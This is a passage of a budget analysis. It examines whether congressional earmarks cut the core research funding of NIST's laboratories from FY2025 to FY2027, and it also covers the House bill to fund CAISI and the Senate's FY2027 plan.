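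The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from FY2027 to FY2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. As with the CHIPS and Science Act targets, NIST would receive the money only if Congress also appropriated it.

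At the same meeting the committee approved other bills that would have NIST track AI flaws, develop ways to document AI models and support standards for determining the origin of digital content. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have also included CAISI in a broader draft law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

Senate appropriators released their own plan in November 2026. The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the bill supports at NIST and two other science agencies, but gives no amount for it. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the House and Senate have not yet agreed on a final FY2027 budget, and the current continuing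 resolution expires on 11 December.

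## Did earmarks take the laboratories' money? The budgets of FY2025 to FY2027

Earmarks have repeatedly hidden cuts to NIST's laboratories by enlarging the agency's total, but later budgets only weakly support the idea that earmarks caused those cuts. FY2025 had no earmarks, and core research money stayed at $857.2 million. In FY2026 earmarks reached $663.2 million, the most since Congress revived them, but core research money fell by only $13.3 million. The White House has also proposed much deeper cuts to the laboratories without requesting any earmarks.

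### Who blamed earmarks, and for what

In March 2024 Axios cited unnamed sources who expected NIST to struggle with its assignments and singled out "earmarked reductions" as especially harmful. Joseph Hoefer, the AI policy lead at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, used the same unusual phrase in another Axios story that month. He was probably one of the unnamed sources, so the two stories may rest on the same opinion. Neither story names a NIST program that lost money to an earmark.

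Hoefer described the earmarks as "compounding an overall decline in funding", which makes them one cause among several. Thomas and colleagues made an even narrower claim, that earmarks had "impinged" on NIST's increase in FY2022, when core research money grew by about 3%.

Such statements can mean that earmarks hide a cut, because the total grows while the agency's own money shrinks. They can also mean that earmarks cause the cut, because Congress would otherwise have given NIST some of the earmarked money.

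Earmarks almost certainly hide cuts. In FY2024, the research account grew by 13%, but the laboratories had less to spend. It happened again in FY2026. In its summary of that year's bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee advertised $1.25 billion "to spur research advances" in fields such as AI and quantum information science, but $405.3 million of that was for earmarks, and core research money had fallen. To avoid this problem, AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), an online budget tracker, leaves earmarks out of its charts unless otherwise noted.

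Causation is harder to establish because nobody can observe the budget that Congress would have written without earmarks. The table gives the later budgets in millions of dollars, from slides that Szakal presented in March 2026 and updated in June.

| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research account | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
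| Core research money | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Industrial technology account | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction account | 87.8 | 385.9 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks in the construction account | 0 | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs to NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| All earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Base budget | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

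### FY2025: no earmarks, and no more money for research

Congress funded NIST for all of FY2025 under a continuing resolution instead of passing a new budget. This left the Commerce, Justice, Science bill without any earmarks, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST's total fell by $303.0 million, exactly the amount of its FY2024 earmarks, and none of that money went to the laboratories.

The earmark money does not seem to have gone to other agencies in the bill either. The bill apparently just became smaller when the earmarks disappeared, falling from $83.5 billion in FY2024 to about $82.4 billion in FY2025 (James 2026, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*).

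This is weak evidence against the causal claim, however, because the resolution carried over the laboratories' $857.2 million from FY2024 instead of setting a new amount. Congress had set that amount in a budget that included earmarks.

Senate appropriators' draft from the summer of 2024 better shows what they wanted for FY2025. CRA (2024) reported that the draft would have cut the research account by 1.9%, to $1.06 billion, but that the account excluding earmarks would have grown by over 13%. Those percentages imply at least $969 million for core research and no more than about $91 million for earmarks, down from $222.8 million in FY2024.

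The Senate draft included more money for laboratories and less for earmarks, but the drop in earmarks was probably smaller than it looks. A Senate draft normally contains only senators' projects, and House members' projects are added in the final bill. The House had also approved less for the account, but the draft still suggests that the laboratories might have received a substantial increase if Congress had finished the FY2025 budget.

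### FY2026: where the money for earmarks came from

President Trump signed the FY2026 budget on 23 January 2026. Earmarks made up about 36% of NIST's total appropriation and almost a third of its research account. Core research money fell by 1.6%, but funding for repairs rose by $40.2 million, or 46%, so the base budget grew by $26.9 million.

Most of the earmark money must have come from outside NIST's own programs. If those programs had supplied all of it, the agency would have lost more than half of its base budget.

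The figures in James suggest where the money came from. The whole bill grew by only $185 million, but the Commerce Department's share rose by $744 million, and NIST, with its new earmarks, accounted for $690 million of that. The science agencies lost $712 million, including $310 million from the National Science Foundation (a 3.4% cut, according to AIP), with nearly all the rest from NASA. This does not prove that any particular university building replaced a NASA mission, and the White House had its own reasons for wanting both agencies cut.

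Federal Budget IQ counted more than $1.7 billion of earmarks in the whole bill, up from none the year before. Since the bill grew by much less than that, funding for everything else fell by about $1.5 billion, or 1.8%. The 1.6% cut to core research was close to this average.

That comparison is probably the best evidence that earmarks hurt the laboratories in FY2026. But it points to a small loss shared across the whole bill, and it assumes that Congress would have spent as much on the bill without earmarks. The FY2025 budget gives reason to doubt that assumption.

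Congress also chose to increase NIST's repair budget while cutting its core research, and a third of the increase would have been enough to prevent the cut. NIST planned to use the repair money to begin modernizing the Gaithersburg utility plant and to replace two chillers in Boulder, among other projects. In research, it planned to protect critical and emerging technologies, communications, cybersecurity and measurement services, and to spread the cut over its other work.

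### FY2027: a research account of exactly $1 billion

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, according to the American Educational Research Association's notice *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The committee's Democrats calculated that the bill would cut funding for NIST's research programs by $119 million, or 14%, from FY2026.

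The bill provides exactly $1 billion for the research account, with $725.4 million for core research and $274.6 million for earmarks. The committee may have chosen the total first, in which case each dollar it added for a local project left a dollar less for the laboratories.

But the committee may instead have started from the White House request of $729.2 million for core research. Adding the earmarks brings that to $1,003.8 million, so the committee would have had to take only $3.8 million from the laboratories to reach a round $1,000 million. The published figures fit both explanations, so the earmarks could have cost the laboratories either $274.6 million or $3.8 million.

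The account's total was a whole number of millions of dollars every year from FY2022 to FY2024, while the core research amounts were less round. Appropriators may well adjust core research last to make the total round, but a round total does not show how large that adjustment was.

A large cut to the laboratories can have causes other than earmarks. The White House requested no earmarks, yet it asked for $114.7 million less core research money than in FY2026. AIP reported that the administration justified its cuts to NIST by citing "wasteful spending" at the agency. The administration's FY2026 request had been even lower, at $707.2 million, but Congress rejected most of that cut.

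The House could have rejected the FY2027 cut too. It restored the $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership that the White House wanted to eliminate, and it found $274.6 million for earmarks. But it cut the laboratories by slightly more than the White House had requested, which suggests that they were a lower priority for the committee. The National Science Foundation, which does not receive earmarks through this bill, took an even larger cut of 20%.

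### The Senate's plan and the unfinished budget

Senate appropriators published their bill on 12 November 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that it would modestly increase funding for the National Science Foundation and for NASA's science programs, which the House wanted to cut by 20% and 17%, respectively.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but does not show whether that includes earmarks. If the figure is the agency's rounded total, NIST's base budget would fall by at least $34 million from FY2026, with or without earmarks in the total. If the figure excludes earmarks, the base budget would still be larger than in the House bill.

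These amounts can all change, because the bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is marked as a draft for a committee meeting and the two chambers still have to agree on a final version. If they fail, another full-year continuing resolution could again remove the earmarks without raising core research funding.

### Other explanations for the cuts

Limits on total spending explain much of the pressure in FY2024. Ambrose (2024), in *Science Agencies Squeezed Under Budget Caps for FY24 and FY25*, traced that year's cuts to the 2023 deal to raise the federal debt limit. The deal held non-defense spending roughly flat in FY2024 and allowed a 1% increase in FY2025. Agencies without earmarks also received far less than they requested. Axios reported that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, for example, asked for $325 million and got $233 million.

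Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat on the House Science Committee, told FedScoop that the losses were "solely in the hands of Republicans who pushed for these cuts". Her explanation fits the caps, which House Republicans had demanded, but it leaves out the earmarks that individual lawmakers requested.

Spending limits do not explain why NIST did worse than some other agencies. Excluding one-time money, NIST's base budget fell by 6.1% in FY2024, while the National Science Foundation's budget rose by about 2%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.06 billion. Ambrose reported 8% cuts for both agencies, but much of that similarity comes from one-time money, including the foundation's $1 billion supplement in FY2023. Earmarks could be part of the reason NIST did worse, since NIST had them and the foundation did not.

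However, Congress does not appear to have simply converted NIST's base budget into earmarks. If it had, one should have risen as the other fell. Instead, both rose in FY2022, FY2023 and FY2026, both fell in FY2024, and both would fall again under the House's FY2027 bill.

The research account alone gives more support to the claim that earmarks took the laboratories' money. Its earmarks rose in both FY2024 and FY2026, and core research money fell both times. But the increase in earmarks was about two and a half times as large in FY2026 as in FY2024, while the cut to core research was less than half as large.

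NIST's budget was also growing slowly before earmarks returned. The totals in James rose from $952.0 million in FY2017 to $1,034.5 million in FY2021, or about 2.1% a year. From FY2021 to FY2026, the base budget grew by about 2.7% a year, but prices rose much faster than in the earlier period, so NIST's money lost more of its value.

Even if Congress abolished earmarks, NIST would have to compete for the money with other agencies funded from the same fixed sum, and some of them have strong claims to it. The Senate's FY2027 bill would give the Census Bureau about $454 million more than in FY2026 and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, about $179 million more. Together, these increases nearly equal all of NIST's FY2026 earmarks. In its explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee called the 2030 census a constitutional obligation and described its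 own resources as limited.

### The case for earmarks

Supporters of earmarks can reply that the money still pays for research, but elsewhere. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Senator Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland defended the state's FY2026 projects, arguing that "we must invest in our state" and listing research, science teaching laboratories and air quality studies among the benefits.

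Earmarks may be especially valuable to institutions that seldom win large federal grants. Now that NIST's competitive grants for university buildings have ended, a college appears to need an earmark to get money from the construction account. The rules require a clear connection to the agency's mission, according to Federal Budget IQ, but one is hard to see in the library renovation funded from NIST's budget in FY2022.

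Earmarks may also help a spending bill pass, which could benefit NIST, because lawmakers have more reason to vote for a bill that funds projects at home. The FY2026 bill gave NIST's own programs and buildings $26.9 million more than they received under the FY2025 continuing resolution, although the laboratories lost money. It is unclear whether earmarks won that bill any votes, and the 32–28 committee vote on the House's FY2027 bill shows that they do not guarantee broad support.
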